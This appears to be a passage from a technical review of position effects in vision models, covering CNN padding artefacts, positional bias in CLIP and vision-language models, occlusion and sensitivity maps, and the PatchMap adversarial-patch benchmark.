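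The effect on the traffic light detector was much larger. This detector uses 512 feature maps to detect small objects at 45 by 80 positions. Even on the zero input, a band of positions near the top had raised scores for "background" and lowered scores for "traffic light". A small light depends on only a few of these positions. If they all lie in the band, the detector can miss a plainly visible light, as in the example with a score of 7%.

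Alsallakh and colleagues fixed most of this by filling the padding with a mirror image of the nearby feature values. This made the scores much more even across the frame, and the detector found lights in the former blind spots. After retraining, AP rose from 49.6% to 57.0% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 3.7% to 8.4% at 0.75. The right and bottom borders remained difficult because the input size still caused uneven padding.

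Zero padding can make training and inference up to 50% faster than mirror padding, and some networks largely learn to correct for the zeros. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) tested several kinds of padding in a network that increases image resolution. The network reduced the extra error near the edge to about the same level with all of them. Overall error was slightly higher with zeros, perhaps because the correction uses some of the network's capacity.

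### Padding-aware neurons

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched for individual filters that detect padding. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare each filter's outputs in the outermost row or column on each side with its outputs in the rest of the feature map. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

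An ordinary edge detector can also respond at the border, because the step from the image to the padding zeros resembles an edge. To exclude such filters, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also compared the border outputs with only the most extreme outputs from the centre. They counted a filter as padding-aware if the statistic was above 0.5 in both comparisons.

This test identified 81 padding-aware filters in ResNet-50 (2.0%), 138 in MobileNetV3 (2.7%) and 58 in GoogLeNet (1.7%). Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that such filters make up at least 1.5 to 3% of the total. The exact share is uncertain because lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the ResNet-50 count from 81 to 193, and their breakdown of the MobileNetV3 filters by border adds up to 193 instead of 138.

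Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then removed the border signal from ResNet-50 by switching only the 81 padding-aware filters from zero padding to reflected feature values, without retraining. Over the ImageNet validation images, the network's total confidence in "cheetah" rose by 10%, and its total confidence in "drum" fell by 9%. Confidence rose by more than 5% for 99 classes, all but five of them specific kinds of animal, and fell by more than 5% for 111 classes, only one of them an animal. ResNet-50 therefore seems to use the border signal as evidence against many animal classes. The researchers suggest that photographers may frame animals more carefully, but they did not test this.

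Switching the padding of 81 randomly chosen filters across the same layers had very little effect on most classes. This is a weak control because the random sample excluded the filters known to respond most strongly to padding.

Removing the signal rarely changed the predicted label. Among the 5,000 images whose scores changed most, the original and altered networks assigned different labels to only 67. However, most ImageNet objects are well away from the border, so this result is weak evidence about small objects near it.

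Padding-aware filters may be useful where the framing is always the same, as in retinal scans, and harmful where objects can appear anywhere. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also warn that a row of zeros inside an image would trigger these filters, and recommend adding such rows to some training images.

### Why a large detector study found no central advantage

Zheng and colleagues moved cut-out objects to different cells of a grid and found no advantage for central positions. This seems to conflict with the evidence for blind spots, but the studies differ in object size, the positions tested and how they average results.

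| Study | Objects | Positions | Result measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Cut-outs of 20 classes, scaled to one size | Nine cells of 200 pixels | AP for each cell | No central advantage |
| Alsallakh and colleagues | One small traffic light | Many, across the frame | Score at each position | Blind band near the top |
| *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* | Cut-outs of 40 to 144 pixels in an 800-pixel crop | Set distances from the border | Detection rate and confidence | Drop near borders and corners, mainly for small objects |
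| Szabó and Horváth | Main objects of 100 photographs | Shifts up to the image edge | Classification accuracy | Abrupt drop close to the edge |

The choice of positions is the best explanation, as it is for Szabó and Horváth's failures close to the edge. Nine positions are too few to rule out a narrow blind band. Each grid cell is a third of the frame's height, or 15 of the traffic light detector's 45 rows, so a band three rows high would fill only a fifth of a cell, and an object in the middle of the cell could lie completely outside it. The band could also be away from the border, since the traffic light detector worked both above and below its own band.

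*An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* kept the network and backgrounds the same and found that performance near the border dropped most for small objects. A large object covers more of the feature map, so part of it is likely to lie outside a narrow band along the border.

But size cannot be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 also failed on the main objects of ordinary photographs once they reached the edge. In one of Szabó and Horváth's examples, its confidence that a bird was a junco, a small songbird, fell from 74% to 0.7%, and it labelled the bird an ostrich with 99% confidence. Padding may not be the main cause here, because VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, whose weights for each position depend on where objects appeared in training.

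Averaging over classes could hide some position effects, since the padding signal in ResNet-50 raises confidence in some classes and lowers it in others. But a position where the detector missed nearly everything would still show up in the average, and none of the nine cells showed such a failure.

Padding artefacts appear even on an input of zeros, so the black background does not explain the result. An effect of neighbouring objects is harder to rule out. If all nine cells were filled, only the middle object had neighbours on every side, which could have lowered its score and hidden a small advantage for the centre.

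The grid result is also compatible with networks that encode position throughout the image. ResNet-18 could distinguish two locations 128 pixels from the edge, but distinguishing them does not mean recognizing objects better at one of them. Padding can therefore supply position information everywhere and still cause failures in only a few places.

The studies used different networks, so the difference between GFocal and the traffic light detector could also come from their design or training. A direct test would move Zheng and colleagues' cut-outs across GFocal's input in steps of a few pixels, one object at a time and at two or more sizes.

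## Position effects in vision-language models

Vision-language models connect images to text in one of two ways. CLIP and its relatives compress the image into one vector and each candidate caption into another, then pick the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL pass all the patch tokens to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Both kinds are more accurate in some parts of the image than in others, but the patterns differ, and the causes probably differ too.

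### One object in 81 cells

*CIVET* tests for position effects with simple pictures, each showing one coloured shape on a black background in one cell of a 9 by 9 grid. Four shapes, six colours and three finishes (plain, matte or glossy) make 72 objects, and placing each in all 81 cells makes 5,832 scenes. The model answers questions about the object's shape, colour or finish by choosing from a list. The researchers shuffled the lists because the order of the options also affects the answers. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA models always did best when the correct answer came first. When it was in the worst position, their accuracy was only 33 to 67% of their accuracy when it came first.

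Where a single model fails in the image can depend on the question. LLaVA-NeXT 13B recognized shapes almost perfectly in the lower part of the frame but scored only 83% and 90% in the top corners. On questions about finish, its accuracy peaked at 81% near the centre and fell as low as 45% towards the corners, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The maps for colour had no such gradient. Molmo and Qwen2-VL rarely named the wrong colour, and their better and worse cells were mostly scattered across the frame. With 72 objects in each cell, one wrong answer lowers the cell's accuracy by 1.4 points. If Molmo's errors (2% of its answers) were spread randomly across the 81 cells, about 19 cells would have none and about five would have four or more, so cells at 100% would lie next to cells below 95%. The scatter may therefore come from a few difficult combinations of object and position, and other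 objects might fail in other cells. Such a map has little spatial pattern for smooth interpolation to use.

Molmo's weakness in the top right corner is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared on three different questions. The model did worst there on colour, and it was almost perfect on shape everywhere except that corner. Its accuracy on finish was lowest on the right side of the frame, especially at the top.

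Shuffling the options adds some noise, since two cells can differ in the order of the options as well as the object's position. The researchers also placed cut-out photographs of a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant in every cell, but three objects per cell are too few for a map. All five models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Central and off-centre objects in CLIP

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* compares central with off-centre objects in 17 CLIP-type models. Its main test uses 418 photographs of an object and a piece of furniture. In 105 of them, the object is on the furniture and usually near the middle of the picture (on average 6% of the image diagonal away, where a corner is 50% away). In the other 313, which count as off-centre, the object is to the left or right of the furniture (on average 26 to 27% from the middle) or underneath it (19%). The model has to pick the caption that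 names both the object and the furniture over three others, which name only the object, only the furniture, or something else.

All 17 models did worse on the off-centre photographs, by 17.5 to 56.0 percentage points. The table shows four of the models, two released by OpenAI and two from the open-source OpenCLIP project. B and L stand for base and large networks, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The last three columns come from a second test, which uses synthetic images.

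| Model | Photographs: centre | Off-centre | Gap | Synthetic: centre | Off-centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 3.8 |

OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for only 10.5% of the off-centre photographs. Random choice among four captions would give 25%, so this model systematically scores a wrong caption higher than the right one. In one published example, moving a pot away from the middle of the image makes CLIP score "a chair" higher than "a pot and a chair". The pot may still influence the image vector, but too little to give the longer caption the higher score.

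The photographs differ in more than the object's position. An object on a table and one under it may differ in lighting, apparent size and background, and people may describe the two scenes differently in the captions CLIP learned from. When the object moves off-centre, the furniture may occupy the centre of the picture. Repeating the test without the "underneath" photographs gave similar results (the gap for OpenAI ViT-L/14 fell to 13.8 points, while the gap for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 rose to 57.7). This does not remove the problem, because being beside a chair is still a different relation from being on it.

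The synthetic images remove this problem because each contains a single object on a textured background, with no spatial relation to other objects and no competing furniture. Each object appears at the same size in two images, once in the central cell of a 7 by 7 grid and once in a random cell of the outer ring. The researchers took 100 images from each of ten classes in three datasets, which gives 3,000 objects and 6,000 test images for each object size. The scores in the table are for the smallest objects, which are one patch wide.

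On the synthetic images, the gap shrinks to between 2.1 and 4.5 points. Most of the gap on photographs therefore probably comes from the change of scene or from competition between the two objects, and much less from position alone. The most biased of the four models also differs between the two tests. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has the largest gap on photographs and the smallest on synthetic images, while the reverse is true of OpenAI ViT-L/14.

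A small gap in points can still matter when accuracy is low. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so OpenAI ViT-B/32 scores 9.1 points above chance in the centre and 5.7 in the outer ring, a loss of more than a third. The other three models lose between 15 and 29% of their accuracy above chance. The smallest gap, 2.1 points, is about two standard errors, assuming the central and outer images are independent samples, so the evidence for that model alone is modest.

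### One picture among nine

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Balance*, moved a whole picture instead of an object. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* is a later version of the same study. The researchers combined each of 10,000 captioned pictures with eight unrelated pictures in a 3 by 3 composite, placing the captioned picture in each of the nine cells in turn. They then asked the model whether any picture in the composite matched the caption. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each cell, assuming the study numbers its cells in reading order.

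| Cell | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 68.9 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 81.9 |
| Top middle | 77.6 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Top right | 70.9 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Middle left | 58.5 | 71.0 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Centre | 69.8 | 65.9 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| Middle right | 62.5 | 68.4 | 79.0 | 83.6 |
| Bottom left | 55.2 | 65.9 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Bottom middle | 63.9 | 72.4 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
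| Bottom right | 57.2 | 68.8 | 77.6 | 83.1 |

With 10,000 questions per cell, the standard error is at most half a point, so even Qwen2.5-VL-7B's range of 4.2 points is a real effect. The pattern differs between models. Both LLaVA models do well in the top row, while Gemma3 does worst in the right-hand column. No model does best in the centre, and for LLaVA-v1.6 the centre ties for the worst cell.

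The results also conflict with those of *CIVET*, in which LLaVA-NeXT models did worst in the top corners. The two studies used LLaVA models built on different language models and tested them with different questions and pictures. Either difference could explain the reversal.

Another weakness is that "No" is never the correct answer. The captioned picture is somewhere in all 90,000 composites, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100%. This matters little when comparing cells for one model, because a captioned picture that was absent would have no position, and the rate of false "Yes" answers would be a single number for the whole map. But it makes comparisons between models much less reliable. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 70.1%, compared with 82.5% for the 7B version, and the larger model may just be stricter about what counts as a match.

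### Pooling and causal attention

A CLIP model reduces its patch tokens to one vector, a step called pooling. Many versions use a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches through attention and whose final value becomes the image vector. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, the model loses information about off-centre objects at this step. In the paper's example images, the class token's attention in the last layer concentrates on the centre, while other tokens still attend to objects near the edge.

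The study supports this by breaking image vectors down into words. If $x$ is the image vector and the columns of $C$ are the vectors of a list of words, the method finds non-negative weights $w$ that minimize

$$\lVert Cw-x\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The method represents an image as a weighted sum of words, using one term to make the sum match the image and a second to keep the number of words small. For a photograph with a dog in the centre, "table" gets a weight of 0.121, "dog" 0.034 and "puppy" 0.018. When the dog is at the edge, "dog" and "puppy" drop out of the list of top concepts. But the second term pushes small weights to exactly zero, so a concept can drop off the list even though it is still present, more weakly, in the image's vector. In the study, the bias also occurs in CLIP variants without a class token, so pooling through a class token can't be the whole cause.

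Zhu and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the vision encoder does not cause the position effects. They pasted 1,000 pictures onto a white background in each of the nine cells and compared the visual features with the caption's word vectors. The similarity hardly changed from cell to cell in any of the five models tested. When they whited out parts of the composites, the important regions moved with the captioned picture, but that test measures the response of the whole model, so it cannot by itself rule out the encoder as a cause.

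The two findings are compatible because the models use different outputs of the encoder. A CLIP classifier uses only the pooled vector, while LLaVA and similar models use the patch tokens, which still represent off-centre objects. Results from *CIVET* support this explanation. The study tested whether models could identify an object's position in the frame from nine options. CLIP scored 14%, little better than the 11% expected from guessing. The LLaVA-NeXT models scored 42% and 47% with an encoder taken from CLIP, which, according to the study, their training left unchanged. The patch tokens must therefore contain positional information that the pooled vector lacks or that the caption comparison cannot use.

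This experiment does not fully rule out the encoder as a cause of the position effects. A lone picture on a white background is an easy test because the encoder has no other pictures to represent. If the encoder represents pictures less well when they have eight neighbours, this experiment would not detect it.

If the patch tokens are sound, the language model must treat them unequally. Zhu and colleagues first attributed this to its rotary position encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. The LLaVA results contradict a common version of this theory, that attention fades with distance. The text comes after the image, so the top row of the image, which is furthest from the question, would then have the least influence. A test in which Zhu and colleagues varied the resolution also contradicts it, because the bias at far positions was worse at low resolution, where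 fewer tokens separate them from the text.

The later version of the study attributes the position effects to causal attention, the rule that each token in a language model can draw only on the tokens before it. Image tokens enter row by row, so the token for the top left patch can draw on no other part of the image, while the one for the bottom right can draw on all of it. On the simplest reading, models should do worst on pictures in the top row, whose tokens have the least context. That fits the shape results for LLaVA-NeXT on single objects, but not the results on composites, where both LLaVA models did well in the top row. The difference in context therefore does not by itself predict in which cells a model will fail.

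### How much the proposed fixes help

For CLIP models with a class token, *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* proposes to change the attention in the last layer. The class token normally gives part of its attention to itself. The fix sets that part to zero and rescales the rest. If $A_{0j}$ is the class token's attention to patch $j$, the new value is

$$\tilde A_{0j}=\frac{A_{0j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_{0k}}$$

On the photographs, this raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 8.9 points across the four models in the CLIP table. Accuracy on central objects also rose, by 4.6 points, so the average gap narrowed only from 36.3 to 32.0 points. On the synthetic images the gap barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.43 points. The gap persists because the fix makes the image vector depend more on the patches without changing the balance between them. It divides every patch's attention by the same number, so a central patch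 that had ten times the attention of an edge patch still has ten times as much. The fix's modest success is therefore weak evidence that attention to the centre causes the bias.

The other fix for CLIP is to find objects with Grounding DINO and draw red boxes around them before giving the image to the model. Across all 17 models, off-centre accuracy rose by an average of 7.7 points, though one model gained 40.0 and another lost 10.1. The average gap between central and off-centre accuracy fell from 37.1 to 22.4 points, but nearly half of that drop came from lower accuracy on central objects. On the synthetic images, the boxes widened the gap from 3.5 to 4.8 points. The method also depends on Grounding DINO to find the overlooked object, and Mütze and colleagues found that it has its own blind spots on road scenes.

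For models that include a language model, Zhu and colleagues first tried giving all image tokens the same position number, without retraining. LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy on the composites rose from 65.0% to 96.4%, and the range across cells shrank from 22.4 points to 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B became slightly less accurate, and its accuracy varied slightly more across cells.

Much of the apparent improvement in the LLaVA-NeXT result, possibly most of it, could come from a general shift towards answering "Yes", which is always the correct answer. If the change had only multiplied the odds of a "Yes" by the same factor in every cell, a factor of about 14 would produce the new average, and the range would shrink to about 3.4 points because every cell would be close to 100%. The observed range is smaller still, so the fix probably does make accuracy more even across cells. Testing composites without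 the captioned picture would show how much of the improvement comes from the general shift.

The fix in the later version targets causal attention. Before the language model processes the image tokens $v_i$, it adds a share of their average $g$ to each one:

$$v_i'=v_i+\lambda\,(1-\cos(v_i,g))\,g$$

Tokens that differ most from the average receive the most of it, so every token carries some information about the whole image, wherever it comes in the sequence. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 0.5 for the other models. They also prove that the change loses no information as long as the original token can be recovered from the new one, the average and the similarity between them, but this does not show that the language model will make better use of the new tokens.

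With this change, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 70.1% to 86.1% on the composites, and the variance across cells fell from 0.95 to 0.12. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained only 1.2 points, and its variance rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.31. The researchers also trained each modified model on 10,000 examples of images with instructions but compared it with an original that had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from the training alone.

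Gains were much smaller on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph, where the answer is often "No". Five models with the modification and the short training gained between 0.1 and 2.5 points. LLaVA-v1.5, which Zhu and colleagues retrained from scratch, improved more, from 81.4% to 87.0%, but an older method that rearranges causal attention reached 86.9%. On HallusionBench, another test of false claims about images, three of the five models got worse. None of these benchmarks measures accuracy by position, so they cannot confirm that the fix removes a spatial bias outside the composites.

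### Maps of where wrong answers land

Some studies publish a map that resembles an error map but shows something else. The tester asks the model where an object is, and plots the answers. Let $c$ be the true cell and $\hat c$ the cell that the model names. The map then shows

$$D(d)=\Pr[\hat c-c=d \mid \hat c\neq c]$$

for each offset $d$, combining targets from all over the frame. A dark cell just above the centre of this map means that the model often answers one row too high. It does not mean that the model fails for objects in the upper part of the image. To find that out, the tester would have to sort the same answers by the true cell $c$.

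In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) made such a map by marking one cell of a puzzle board with a magenta dot and asking models for its row and column. Of the wrong answers, 75% from Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and 47% from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking were cells immediately above, below or beside the target. If wrong answers were spread evenly over an 8 by 8 board, at most 6% would be in those cells. The models seem to perceive roughly where the dot is but miscount the rows or columns.

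Two other results support this explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy falls from 40.4% on a 6 by 6 board to 8.8% on a 12 by 12 board, which has more cells to count. Its overall accuracy rose from 23.3% to 75.4% when Zhang and colleagues printed row and column numbers along the edges of the board. Miscounting could also produce a true error map in which errors increase with distance from the edge where the count starts, since mistakes should accumulate along the way. Sorting the answers by target cell would show whether this happens.

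Asking for a row and column also avoids the ambiguity of position words. When *CIVET* asked people where a yellow star was, their answers matched the study's nine equal sections only 73% of the time. People tended to use "centre" for a narrow strip and "left" or "right" for everything else. A model that uses the words the same way is marked wrong near the boundaries even if it locates the star correctly.

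Zhang and colleagues also improved localization without changing the language model. They trained only the vision encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, using questions about the contents and positions of cells, and localization accuracy rose from 23.3% to 90.8%. The encoder may therefore contribute to position errors, if the training repaired a defect in the patch tokens. But the training may instead have added explicit coordinates that make up for the language model's poor counting, much as the printed numbers do.

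The same study includes two models from late 2026. GPT-6.1 located 89.7% of the marked cells and Gemini 3.8 Flash located 97.0%. GPT-6.1's accuracy still fell with board size, from 95.0% on the smallest boards to 79.6% on the largest. On maze boards in flat colours without grid lines, it located only 43.3% of the cells, but printed row and column numbers raised this to 88.8%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash also named the object in the marked cell correctly in all 960 trials, so its accuracy on this task did not vary across the positions tested. GPT-6.1 was correct in 94.3% of trials, so its accuracy could vary somewhat by position. But the objects are simple game pieces, and the dot shows the model where to look. Neither result shows how well these models notice an unmarked object near the edge of a photograph.

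## Covering or altering one region at a time

The simplest way to make a sensitivity map is occlusion. The tester covers a square with a fixed filling, runs the model, moves the square a few pixels and runs the model again. Let $m_u$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the square at position $u$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $b$ be the baseline value. The sensitivity for class $c$ is the class score on the original image minus the score on the covered one:

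$$S_c(u)=s_c(x)-s_c\big((1-m_u)\odot x+m_u\odot b\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this formula with a baseline of zero and covers a single input value at a time. A positive $S_c(u)$ means that covering the region lowered the score for the class, and a negative one means that covering it raised the score.

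*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* recorded the classifier's outputs and the activity of one internal feature map at each position of its grey square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian". Where the square hid the face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". The feature map's activity did not always match the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to a wheel.

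### The size and spacing of the squares

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) compared several square sizes on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Covering a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the resulting map of which pixels counted for or against the class was hard to interpret. Squares of 10 pixels gave a readable map, and very large squares gave a blurred one. The maps for large squares were not simply averages of the maps for small ones, so a tester cannot calculate one from the other. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly warns that, in tissue images, a large square can hide several features at once, while a small one amplifies noise.

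When squares overlap, testers usually give each pixel the average score of all the squares that contain it, which blurs the map. Suppose that the score depends on one pixel alone and that covering it costs $d$. If a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels moves one pixel at a time, a pixel $i$ columns and $j$ rows away (both less than $k$) receives

$$d\left(1-\frac{|i|}{k}\right)\left(1-\frac{|j|}{k}\right)$$

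Covering an image with 10-pixel squares can make a single decisive pixel appear as a patch 19 pixels wide. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves more generally that a pixel's score can include effects that don't involve that pixel.

The stride determines how many times the model must run and which details a square can hide completely. With squares of width $k$ and stride $t$, a detail away from the image edge is certain to fit inside some square only if it is at most $k-t+1$ pixels wide. The table compares settings from two software libraries, Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* and MONAI, which is for medical images. The last two rows are calculated from those settings.

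| | Xplique, default | Xplique, worked example | MONAI, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 pixels | 10 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Stride | 3 pixels | 2 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Filling | 0 | 0.5 | Fades to 0 at the centre of the square |
| Runs for a 224-pixel image | About 5,500 | About 11,700 | About 360 |
| Widest detail certain to fit | 1 pixel | 9 pixels | 5 pixels |

When a region is covered, Xplique returns the drop in the score, while MONAI returns the resulting probability, so low values in MONAI mark the important regions. MONAI's documentation tells users to look for "more negative values", even though probabilities cannot be negative.

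Covering one region at a time misses duplicated evidence, whatever the settings. If either ear is enough for the model to identify a dog, covering one ear changes the model's output little.

### Raw scores and probabilities

A map of probabilities exaggerates some losses of evidence and understates others. In a model with two classes, covering a region might lower the correct class's raw score by 4. If that score was 8 above the other class's, the confidence falls from 99.97% to 98.2%, which would barely show on a map. If it was 1 above, the confidence falls from 73% to 5%.

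Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this by comparing the logarithm of the odds before and after the change:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=s_c-\log\sum_{j\neq c}e^{s_j}$$

In the example, the log odds fall by 4 in both cases. Unlike the raw score $s_c$, they still depend on the other classes. If covering a region lowers every class's score by 4, the raw-score map shows a large drop even though the probabilities don't change.

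Maps of the raw class scores and maps made after the softmax step can both be useful. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' examples, the network's top three classes were three kinds of elephant. The raw-score maps looked alike because the same features identify any elephant. The softmax maps differed and showed that the network relied on the ears to tell the three apart.

Testers should also check which output their software uses. Xplique's formula specifies the raw score, but by default the library uses whatever the model returns. MONAI applies the softmax function by default, but for single-channel images, such as greyscale scans, it converts each class's score separately, so the result for one class does not depend on the scores of the others.

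### Lost evidence or a strange filling

A drop in the score may mean that the model lost evidence, or that the filling misled it. If $x_{-u}$ is the image with the region truly absent and $x_{\setminus u}$ is the image with the region covered, then

$$S_c(u)=\big[s_c(x)-s_c(x_{-u})\big]+\big[s_c(x_{-u})-s_c(x_{\setminus u})\big]$$

The left bracket is the effect of losing the evidence, and the right bracket is the effect of the filling. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the tester cannot run it on $x_{-u}$ and can measure only the sum of the two brackets.

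The filling itself can strongly affect a model's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out more and more 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 soon changed its labels, even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. With half of each image blacked out at random, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares.

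An occlusion map covers only one square at a time, and a 16-pixel square is 0.5% of a standard ImageNet input, so the filling should matter much less. But the results could still be misleading if the filling itself pushes the model towards one answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking unimportant parts of medical scans pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

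The fill colour matters too. If a region already matches it, as when a black square covers uniformly black fur, $S_c(u)$ is exactly zero, however important the region is. A fill value of 0 is black if pixel values start at 0, but the average colour if the tester has first normalized the image to a mean of 0. Jain and colleagues tried eight colours with LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the network's responses to masked images. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important under different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would.

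What fills a region can differ from what the tester intended. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) adds slight noise to 5-pixel squares and then clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1. Because the images have a mean of 0, the clipping turns every darker-than-average pixel into the average colour. According to the paper, this has a larger effect than the noise and amounts to partial occlusion.

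Filling the region with more realistic content makes the altered image less strange, but it also changes what the map measures. Zintgraf and colleagues filled each square with ten samples from a statistical model of the surrounding pixels and averaged the predictions. A region then scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends generated content because it keeps the image similar to natural examples. However, if the generator redraws the hidden part of an animal, it restores the evidence, and the map will understate that part's importance.

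With a vision transformer, the tester can drop a region's patch tokens instead of filling the region. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer tested this way usually kept its original label, even after losing large parts of the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise describes masked images that ResNet-50 misclassified but that transformers classified correctly without the masked tokens. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their squares blacked out also reduced the problem, but the resulting map describes the retrained network rather than the one in use.

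A tester who cannot retrain a convolutional network can check the map by repeating it with several fillings. A drop that appears with grey, blurred and generated fillings probably reflects lost evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method of this kind makes assumptions, which researchers should report with the map.

### Measuring the effect of very small changes

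Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, do without a filling. They use the network's derivatives to measure its response to very small changes. Let $h$ be a direction of change for the pixels in region $u$, and let $\nabla_u$ be the derivatives with respect to those pixels. For the predicted class $c$, their influence measure is

$$I(u)=\max_h\frac{(h\cdot\nabla_u\log p_c)^2}{\sum_y p_y\,(h\cdot\nabla_u\log p_y)^2}$$

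The numerator is the squared change in the log of the model's confidence, and the denominator measures how much the full set of class probabilities changes. To make a map, Shu and Zhu centre a square 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide on each pixel in turn. One backward calculation per class gives the derivatives for every square, so a ten-class model needs ten backward calculations instead of thousands of runs.

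Shu and Zhu prove that the measure does not depend on the units of the change, so it is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. This helps when comparing pixels with network weights, but it is a drawback for a map. Two regions get the same value if they affect the class probabilities in the same proportions, even if one region's effect on every class is a thousand times smaller.

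The measure also has a ceiling. Write $a_y$ for the change in $\log p_y$. Because the probabilities always sum to one, $\sum_y p_y a_y=0$. For a given $a_c$, the denominator is smallest when $a_y$ is the same for all the other classes, which gives

$$I(u)\le\frac{1-p_c}{p_c}$$

A region reaches this ceiling if its pixels can shift the class probabilities in every direction. With ten classes, this takes nine independent pixel values, which is the number in a 3 by 3 greyscale square. For larger squares, the map should therefore approach a uniform value that depends only on the model's confidence.

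Shu and Zhu's maps partly fit this prediction. The maps were made for DenseNet121, a convolutional classifier, on small colour photographs and handwritten digits. The vulnerable areas were mainly in or around the object and expanded as the squares grew. The image borders were generally less sensitive, so squares there must have been below the ceiling, perhaps because the calculation treats very small derivatives as zero.

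The published examples are the two test images with the highest influence values, a dog that the network labelled a bird (2.22) and a 1 that it labelled a 7 (1.28). If these values are at the ceiling, the network's confidence was only 31% and 44%. Shu and Zhu also changed the highest-scoring pixel in two images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and the prediction changed significantly. Results from two selected images do not show that changing lower-scoring pixels would have been harmless.

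### PatchMap: vulnerability by position

Instead of a neutral filling, a tester can cover each region with a pattern designed to mislead the model. PatchMap, the August 2025 benchmark by Kimhi and colleagues, does this with ready-made patches on ImageNet images. The patterns stay the same, so differences between positions show where the model is vulnerable. The success rate at position $u$ is

$$A(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i(u)\neq y_i\big]$$

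where $N$ is the number of images that the model classifies correctly without a patch, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$, and $\hat y_i(u)$ is the model's label with the patch at $u$.

Kimhi and colleagues report the share of images on which the patch fools the model in at least one position, and the share on which it does so in a random position. The table gives both rates for two patches, "plate" and "electric guitar", on ResNet-50. The last column divides the second rate by the first, which gives the average share of harmful positions in the images where the patch can fool the model.

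| Patch | Width | Fooled in at least one position | Fooled in a random position | Harmful positions per vulnerable image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 pixels | 84% | 39% | 46% |
| Guitar | 50 pixels | 94% | 32% | 34% |
| Plate | 25 pixels | 79% | 19% | 24% |
| Guitar | 25 pixels | 82% | 19% | 23% |

The two rates differ because the higher one counts an image as fooled if even one position is harmful. A 50-pixel patch has 7,744 possible positions on PatchMap's grid. If every image had just one harmful position, the patch would fool 100% of the images in at least one position but only 0.013% in a random one. The higher rate applies if an attacker can choose the position for each image, and the lower one applies if the position is random.

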